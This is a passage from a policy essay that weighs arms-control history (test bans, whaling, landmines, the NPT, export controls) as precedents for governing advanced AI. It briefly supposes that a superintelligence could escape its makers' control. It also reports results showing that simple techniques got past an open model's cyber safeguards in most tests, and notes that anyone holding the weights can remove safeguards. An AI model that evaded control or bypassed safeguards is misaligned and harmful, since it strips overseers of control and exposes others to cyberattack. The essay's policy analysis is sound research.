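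A worldwide network of sensors already monitors for nuclear explosions, but small ones are hard to identify. In early 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The network had recorded two tiny seismic events on the day of the alleged test, 12 seconds apart. According to the VCDNP (2026), a think tank in Vienna, both were well below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level above which the network can be used to identify the cause of an event confidently. The Hiroshima bomb was about 30 times that level. Inspectors could visit the site if the test ban treaty were in force, but it is not, and nobody has independently confirmed the accusation. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that President Trump has threatened to resume American tests in response to this accusation and a similar one against Russia.

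The second halt lasted much longer than the first partly because the nuclear powers had far less need to test by 1996. They had data from some two thousand explosions and could continue to work on weapons with computer simulations and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. France and China insisted on finishing a last series of explosions before stopping. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from a federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, describes complaints during the negotiations that the treaty would freeze each nuclear state's existing advantage. Freezing that advantage was unfair to newcomers and made the treaty much easier for the leading nuclear states to accept. The Cold War had also ended, so better technology does not fully explain why the second halt lasted longer.

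### Commercial whaling

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Most states in the majority had little or no whaling left. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Iceland still had whaling industries, and all four voted against the measure.

The International Whaling Commission's founding treaty of 1946 gave whaling states several legal ways to avoid its moratorium on commercial whaling. A state that formally objects to a new rule within 90 days is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and has hunted commercially under its objection since 1993. Japan also objected but withdrew the objection when the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then used a clause that lets any government license its own citizens to kill whales for scientific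 research. Japanese ships killed hundreds of whales in most years under these permits and sold the meat, which the treaty allows. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific purposes. Japan redesigned the programme and continued it, then left the commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that let it resume whaling.

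The whaling moratorium still did a great deal of good. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year around 1980, whereas the commercial and scientific catch since 1990 has generally been under 2,000 a year. Japan even ended its Antarctic hunt and roughly halved its catch when it left the International Whaling Commission. The fall is not entirely due to the ban, because whaling was already declining before the vote as many stocks had collapsed and cheaper substitutes had replaced whale oil.

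Whaling also shows that inspectors can curb violations. Soviet fleets killed some 180,000 more whales than they reported between the late 1940s and the 1970s, in breach of quotas and protections. Most of the illegal whaling stopped after 1972, when the commission's members began to place foreign observers on one another's ships.

The whaling moratorium was supposed to be temporary. The commission promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new limits, and its scientists devised a cautious way to calculate sustainable catches. The commission accepted this method in 1994 but has never used it. Lifting the ban takes a three-quarters majority, and many members now oppose whaling even if stocks are healthy. In 2018 they voted down Japan's last proposal to resume whaling, by 41 to 27, and three months later Japan announced that it would leave the commission.

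### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. Researchers learned to put it into bacteria in the early 1970s, and some began to worry about creating new diseases. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from tumour viruses. The committee had no legal power and no inspectors, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. It relied on the small number of laboratories that could do the work, and on the fact that most of the scientists in them knew one another and depended on the same journals and public funds.

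The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about eight months. In February 1975 some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that the aim was always to make the research safe enough to continue, and that scientists in the field were the keenest to end the pause. Those scientists would not have accepted much stricter limits.

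Commercial rivalry came later. Genentech, which first made human insulin with the technique, began in 1976. The following year it emerged that a San Francisco team racing others to clone the rat insulin gene had used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved. While Western scientists were drawing up their rules, Biopreparat was recruiting geneticists to make deadlier germs in secret for the Soviet government, and professional disapproval could not affect them.

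### Landmines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is the clearest current example of a popular treaty losing members under threat. Its parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and must destroy their stocks within four years. They have destroyed more than 55 million, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Compliance depends mostly on states' own reports and on Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners. The United States, Russia and China never joined, although the United States largely followed the ban for years.

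A party can leave the Mine Ban Treaty with six months' notice unless it is at war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five cited the danger from Russia. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, and 162 parties remain. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again. Ukraine could not legally withdraw during a war, so it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

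The United States has also loosened its limits on mines. It sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, which Landmine Monitor (2025) says broke a 32-year moratorium on exports. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ended geographical limits on American forces' use of them. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

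The five countries that left the mine ban already knew that mines were useful when they joined, but a Russian invasion seemed unlikely then, so they gave up little by joining. When countries accept a ban because they have little need for a weapon, the ban lasts only as long as the circumstances that keep that need low.

### Why some restraints held

| Restraint | Available substitutes | How visible cheating was |
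|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Nuclear weapons | Almost invisible |
| Chemical weapons, since 1997 | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Visible at declared sites |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Few | Large explosions visible, preparations hidden |
| Nuclear tests, since 1996 | Simulations and old test data | Visible except for very small explosions |
| Commercial whaling, since 1986 | Other oils and meats | Mostly visible |
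| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Other research for a few months | Visible to colleagues |
| Landmines, since 1999 | Other weapons, for states that felt safe | Use visible, stocks hidden |

In the earlier formula for deterrence (*p* × *c* > *g*), a substitute lowers the gain from cheating, *g*, and visibility raises the chance of being caught, *p*. The biological and chemical weapons treaties are useful to compare because the nuclear powers had much the same substitutes in both cases. Only the chemical treaty, which had inspectors, led to the verified destruction of large arsenals. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had collapsed before that treaty took effect, but Soviet whaling fleets also complied much better with whaling limits once observers were aboard.

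The biological case shows that having a substitute for a banned weapon is not enough by itself to stop a state from making it. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still thought it worth employing tens of thousands of people to make anthrax and smallpox. When *p* is close to zero, even a modest gain is enough to make a violation worthwhile.

Ease of exit only partly explains why states leave treaties. A party can leave the biological weapons treaty with three months' notice, the chemical weapons treaty with 90 days' and the landmine treaty with six months', but only the landmine treaty has had a wave of departures. States stay if they see little to gain by leaving or fear how others would react. Formal exits at least give other parties a warning, unlike secret cheating. Norway's right to object to the whaling commission's decisions probably helped to keep it in the commission,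 where it still reports its catches.

### Has any great power given up a weapon it could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Small states have given up such weapons, most obviously under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many of them could rely on a great power for protection. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants the United States and China to stop short of superintelligence.

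They go through the apparent exceptions. Biological weapons could easily harm the side that used them, and British analysts judged that these weapons would add negligible deterrence "next to the megaton bomb". The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, which hardly anyone thought useful. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once the defences looked more promising.

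They describe the ABM Treaty as a limit on deployment, but Article V also banned the two superpowers from developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty lasted for 30 years, including the 1980s, when President Reagan was spending billions of dollars on space-based defence and hoped that it would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Congress insisted that the programme stay within the traditional reading of the treaty. A great power thus restrained research on a weapon that its president thought might be decisive. But most experts doubted that it would be, and each side could already keep the other in check with its offensive missiles.

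The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent for enforcing limits on AI. It brought foreign inspectors into American and Russian military sites for years, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a precedent for international verification. But the two countries gave up little military power by accepting the ban, because they had better weapons and gas does little against troops with masks and protective suits.

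The nuclear test ban is a stronger precedent because the five original nuclear powers gave up something valuable. Nuclear weapons are the most powerful that exist, and testing is the surest way to develop new designs. But these states kept their arsenals, and simulation replaced much of what testing had provided.

Perhaps the best counterexample is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, which most admirals then considered the decisive weapon at sea. They scrapped dozens of ships, including many still under construction, and agreed not to begin new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also capped future battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 16 inches, so the treaty restricted quality as well as numbers. It had no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide. The treaty largely held until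 Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Here too there was a partial substitute, since the navies soon began competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty also capped battleships rather than banning them.

The claim therefore holds in its strict form, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A counterexample is nearly impossible to find, because almost any weapon has some sort of substitute if one looks for it afterwards. There have also been very few chances to disprove the claim. Only the atomic bomb was clearly both overwhelming and irreplaceable, and the effort to put it under international control failed in 1946, early in the Cold War. That one failure is weak support for a general rule. The cases do support the more modest conclusion that great powers have found limits much easier to accept when they could keep most of their security without what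 was banned.

### What carries over to AI

Whether superintelligence has a substitute depends on what governments believe about it. If a state could control one, nothing else would give comparable power, and the record suggests that a ban would be very hard to agree on and even harder to maintain. If it would probably escape its makers' control, as Scher and colleagues expect, it is like an extreme version of a germ weapon that spreads back to the side that released it, and giving it up would not make a state less secure. The danger is that governments might disagree about whether it can be controlled, or that one might change its mind, as Finland and Poland did about mines.

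Bans are harder to secure when the banned activity is commercially valuable. Whaling was a small and shrinking industry in 1982, yet three countries still would not give it up. The chemical industry accepted the chemical weapons treaty because it could go on selling chlorine, and under the ozone treaty manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. MIRI's draft agreement similarly allows people to keep using existing models, but it would deprive AI companies of the better models they expect to earn the most from. The genetic engineers paused before they had an industry to protect, which AI researchers can no longer do. In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading laboratory did.

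The part of AI that consists of knowledge looks most like the cases that went badly. A large data centre is conspicuous, as a battleship was, whereas a better training method can exist in a few people's heads. The 1958–61 pause on nuclear tests lasted 34 months while weapons designers carried on working. If AI researchers did the same during a pause of that length, and the computation needed for a given capability went on falling threefold a year, then by the end it would have fallen by a factor of

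3^(34/12) ≈ 22

The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which methods work. But a company that had also been buying chips could make an enormous jump when the pause ended. This is a good reason to limit chips as well as training runs during a pause. It also supports the draft's restrictions on research, although states could break those rules in secret more easily than the others, as the Soviet Union broke the bioweapons ban through Biopreparat.

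Exemptions can undermine a ban if each government issues its own permits, which is how Japan was able to run a whaling programme under a research clause. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar exception for safety research, but the treaty's technical staff would grant it, which is much safer. The whaling commission's long quarrel also shows the risk in promising to lift a moratorium once scientists agree that doing so is safe. Members can keep blocking the decision for other reasons, and a state that stops believing the promise has a reason to leave.

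A partial ban on superintelligence would also be worth much less than a partial ban on mines or whaling. The landmine treaty has survived without the United States, Russia and China, and every mine its members destroy can no longer kill anyone. The whaling moratorium saved many thousands of whales even though Norway ignored it. If the fear of losing control is justified, a single state or company that builds a superintelligence could undo the restraint of all the others. An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave most of the danger in place.

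## Could dangerous AI be kept to a few states, as nuclear weapons were?

Leading states would give up less under a nonproliferation treaty than under a ban, because they could keep the dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technologies that has a strong precedent, and think it may have to be the foundation of AI governance. Their version, NPT+, would add rules on how the states that have advanced AI may use it.

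The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT divides the world by date. Any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, so the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and nobody else ever can. The main articles are short:

- Article I: the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them.
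- Article II: all other parties promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III: those other parties let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. No party may export such material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear state except under IAEA safeguards.
- Article IV: every party has a right to civilian nuclear technology, and all of them undertake to share it.
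- Article VI: the parties will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. There is no deadline.
- Article X: a party may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

Inspection obligations fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. By September 2021, 178 non-nuclear states had brought the required safeguards agreements into force, according to *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022). The five nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, at facilities they choose to offer.

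At first, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), other states refused to accept a permanent division into haves and have-nots without something in return, and they demanded promises of civilian technology and disarmament. Swango, a historian the paper cites, doubts that this was a trade, because the United States never committed itself to helping the states that signed and kept helping some that did not. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of technology still won over the countries that had to give something up. That promise also became more valuable after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most of the big suppliers began to require nonproliferation commitments from their customers.

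### How the NPT has fared

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. There are nine today, although about 40 countries could build a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, a total that still includes North Korea, the only state to join as a non-nuclear party and later test a weapon. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined in 1991.

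It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Many states could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and a government that doesn't want a bomb gives up nothing by signing. The offer of civilian technology may even have helped some states towards a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states which received nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons and to get them, though one of those studies also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

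The promise of disarmament has fared worst. The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the last three conferences all ended without an agreed document, most recently in New York on 22 May 2026. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

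These quarrels were about particular conflicts, but the drafts also show a deeper problem with disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists provisions that negotiators cut or weakened while seeking a compromise, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament to the nuclear powers' intransigence. The treaty's obligations are still in force. But after 56 years the non-nuclear states have good reason to doubt that the five will ever disarm, and governments considering a similar bargain over AI will know this.

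### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for large training runs and monitor whether countries applied them. Participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. Ordinary computing would be exempt, since the controlled chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

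Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to agree at the start, because together they control the supply of chips. Belfield expects them to have a commercial motive as well as a security one. A country that regulates its own AI companies would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, whose companies could then undercut its own.

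On paper this is fairer than the NPT, because it has no cut-off date and the leading countries would also have to apply the agency's safeguards. Belfield still expects complaints about hierarchy, particularly from large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He thinks the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies without China. The NPT offers some precedent for this, since France and China did not join until 1992. But American intelligence concluded that China had used its freedom from the treaty to help Pakistan's bomb programme in the early 1980s.

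The threat to cut off chips is supposed to work because chips go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive for long. This argument is convincing for keeping a country from the frontier, but much less so for keeping it from a particular dangerous capability, because training also becomes more efficient. MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computing power that a capability requires today would reach it in about 2.1 years, and one with a hundredth in about 4.2. The country would have to learn of the better methods or invent them, but smuggled chips would shorten the wait. Belfield accepts that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

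### Why a country that is behind might accept

Stafford and Trager use game theory to ask when the side that is behind in a race would quit in return for technology. In each round of their model, either of two rivals can do research, which sometimes yields a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that brings a lasting gain to whoever makes it first and a lasting loss to the other. Neither side knows how far away transformative AI is.

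Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, the leader is sure to win, and there are fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

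Whether both sides will take the deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a fair chance of winning. When the laggard is three or more behind, the leader feels so little threat that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Both cooperate only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and find it where the everyday benefits of AI are moderate and the final prize is large. If the everyday benefits are small enough, a distant laggard drops out without being offered anything, and if they are very large, the two sides race whatever the gap.

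They think the NPT fits this pattern. The superpowers offered civilian nuclear technology because several countries could have built a bomb within a decade, and most of them were far enough from having one to find the offer worthwhile.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often fails, though it seems simpler than sharing technology. The gap would widen while the laggard did nothing, until the leader no longer needed to pay. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard never falls further behind, so it can always threaten to start racing again. For some parameter values in the model, the sharing deal holds even when the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research.

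The argument is less encouraging for actual countries. China may be too close behind the United States to accept second place, while most other countries are too far behind to be worth buying off. The model also has only two players, and a third country could upset any bargain between them.

The biggest limitation, as with any club of leading states, is that nothing stops the leader from developing dangerous AI. In the model, transformative AI is a prize, but if its makers would lose control of it, the deal would only determine which country that happened in. A slower race might give the leader more time for safety work, but the leader would have to choose to use the time that way.

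### A single international developer

Another idea from the nuclear era was to have no national programmes at all. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Most of the plan came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Baruch added a rule that no state could veto the punishment of a violator.

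Under the plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. At the end of the year the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

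Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the failure of the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On that view, a company or country that is clearly ahead in AI is badly placed to propose a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, find some encouragement in the same years, because radical schemes won broad support once people saw the danger. They attribute the plan's failure to secrecy and domestic politics as well as the growing Cold War.

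A monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the international authority may enrich uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else's enrichment plant does not have to work out what it is for. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that an AI monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a treaty that restricts many national projects, but that it might erode national sovereignty.

The best-known AI version is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They would share the benefits, and companies could still make narrow systems. The proposal does not explain the hard part, which is how to persuade states to accept the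 moratorium. Belfield suggests a less ambitious alternative in which the United States, its allies and their companies pool their largest training runs, and agreements with adversaries come last.

MAGIC would end the race among its members, but its success would depend on one laboratory being careful and on the members agreeing about who may use what it makes. The laboratory would also need to keep its work secret. Hatz describes a study of the Manhattan Project by Ord, who points out that Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos and argues that rivals would stay close behind an AI project too. The Soviet Union still had to spend years producing its own plutonium, whereas anyone who stole an AI model's weights would have the finished product.

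### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Kaushik and Korda are among many critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, Kaushik objects that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Stewart emphasises that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that much of the work on it happens outside governments. Some of these problems weaken the case for nonproliferation more than others.

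The comparison is strongest for physical inputs, where chips correspond to uranium and plutonium. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control at the source because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59. However, chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find once hidden. The amount needed also keeps changing. The IAEA has for decades used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its benchmark for one bomb, but a comparable figure for AI would be out of date within a year or two.

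Copying is where the analogy fails most badly. Every bomb needs its own uranium, so a country that has made one still has to work for the second. A model needs its thousands of chips only once. If it has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. At a gigabit per second, it takes

(8 × 10¹²) / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours to send anywhere in the world. The recipient still needs chips to run it, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the file. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

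Civilian value matters because the NPT works by sharing the civilian uses of nuclear technology while withholding weapons. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235 and a bomb about 90%, so suppliers can provide fuel without providing bomb material. Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI, because a model that is good at finding and fixing flaws in software is also good at finding flaws to attack. The closest equivalent to supplying reactor fuel is for the leading country to run the model on its own computers and let other countries use it over the internet. The leading country can then refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a related system in which participating states share pools of computing power and serious violators can lose their access. Countries that depend on a foreign supplier have reason to fear being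 cut off for reasons unrelated to abuse, which makes the offer less attractive.

Companies build frontier AI models, whereas governments built all the early nuclear bombs. Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to control than this difference suggests, because a treaty can require states to control their companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and only a few companies can currently afford the largest training runs. A greater difficulty is that some of these companies give their models away as part of their business, which no uranium company has ever done with uranium.

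The use of a dangerous AI model is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because someone can run the model in a rented part of a data centre without attracting any attention. Training is easier to detect. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would draw about five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

Defenders of the analogy concede much of this. Baker, in a study that Hatz cites, argues that verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. Sastry and colleagues apply the nuclear logic of controlling a scarce input to AI, but acknowledge that released weights have no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI. That is true, but it is a reason to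 study nuclear history, not to adopt a nonproliferation treaty. The critics have shown that controlling who trains the largest models would not be enough to control who has them, though they have not shown that states cannot control who trains these models.

### How quickly capability spreads

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long a capability stays with the few companies that first develop it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight models' scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

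Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months on its own index in early 2026. Both estimates may slightly understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

In cybersecurity, where the danger is most immediate, open models also lag closed ones by months. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The July report from Britain's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put two older open models four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

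When one company restricts a dangerous capability, another may still release it, as happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI likewise found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models.

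A treaty that controlled only who may build advanced models would therefore protect the world for a few months, because a licensed builder could publish its model's weights for everyone else to download. The treaty would need its own Article I, banning the release of models with specified dangerous abilities. The ban would have to bind China, whose companies made both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The group of American allies that Belfield considers most likely to form could withhold chips from those companies but could not stop them from publishing models they had already trained.

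Such a rule could make a large difference if it held. On the earlier calculation, a country with a tenth of the necessary computing power would need about two years to reach a capability by itself, but could get it by download within three to seven months. The comparison is rough, since thieves could steal the weights and rivals could train their own models on a closed model's answers. Still, it suggests that preventing release matters at least as much as rationing chips.

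Restricting dangerous AI to a few states would have no effect on models that are already public. AISI points out that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and run copies in private. Governments can only use the time before those models become widespread to repair software and strengthen other defences. That may be a reasonable plan for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws. It is a worse plan for biological weapons, because a vaccine can take months to make and longer to distribute.

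The treaty would also have to be in place before AI gained the capability it was meant to contain. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of the NPT by the end of 1966, but it took another year and a half to produce a text that the UN General Assembly would approve. At the rate downloadable models now catch up with closed ones, a capability that a publicly available closed model had when such talks began would be available to download long before they ended.

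## What can export-control lists do?

A nonproliferation treaty works only if the countries that make the key equipment refuse to sell it to outsiders, so each of them has to know exactly what to refuse. Export-control lists specify this for missiles, nuclear equipment and pathogens. Governments have also used these lists more than any other tool to limit another country's AI. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022.

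### How a list works

Each entry describes an item precisely enough for a company's lawyers or a customs officer to apply. The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, includes rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. American rules describe AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

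An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP stays the same. The main American threshold is a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area.

The seller of a listed item has to apply for a licence to export it. The licensing authority may start by presuming refusal, presuming approval, or neither. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of AI chips. It can go from refusing nearly all applications to routinely approving them without changing the technical description of the chips on the list.

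The authority also asks who will use the item and for what. Sellers need a licence to supply foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List with goods that other buyers can get without one. Checking only a buyer's location would miss a Chinese company's office in Singapore. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that, since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. Under a programme described by Export Compliance Daily (2024), a foreign data centre that passes American vetting can receive chips without a separate licence for each order if its government also gives security assurances.

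Re-export rules continue to apply to goods after the first sale. A buyer in Malaysia who wants to send American chips on to China needs American permission, just as the original seller would. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products that contain American parts or are made with American technology, which is how it can control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Lists can cover software and know-how too, but published information is usually exempt. A US rule from January 2025 added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list but left out open-weight models.

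### The groups that align national lists

If only one country restricts an item, a competitor elsewhere may sell it instead. From 1949, Western governments dealt with this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China. It closed in 1994. Four groups now align their members' lists:

| Group | Began | Members | Covers | Russia | China |
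|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment | In | In |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 43, including the EU | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Out | Out |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, drones and their parts | In | Out |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses | In | Out |

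The four groups are informal arrangements, not treaties. Members agree on a common list, then each government writes it into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. CoCom was also informal, but any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to a communist country. Its successor, Wassenaar, has no such veto. If one member refuses a sale, another may approve it and need only notify the rest. The other three groups expect a member to consult first, so that no member profits from another's refusal.

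The groups have delayed weapons programmes more often than they have stopped them. In the late 1980s members of the missile regime cut off parts for the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, and Argentina cancelled it soon afterwards. North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded the nuclear suppliers' controls by having a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member, make centrifuge parts for Libya. Companies in member countries have also broken the rules. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine used false paperwork to sell the Soviet Union milling machines that helped to make quieter submarine propellers.

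All four multilateral export-control groups change their lists only by consensus. Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this rule to block most significant additions to the Wassenaar list, including some for quantum computers and advanced chip-making tools. Like-minded members responded by adopting nearly identical national controls outside the group. The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted chip-making equipment in 2023 after talks with the United States. In 2024 the United States listed the blocked items and waived its licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls. The European Union added the blocked items to its list in 2025.

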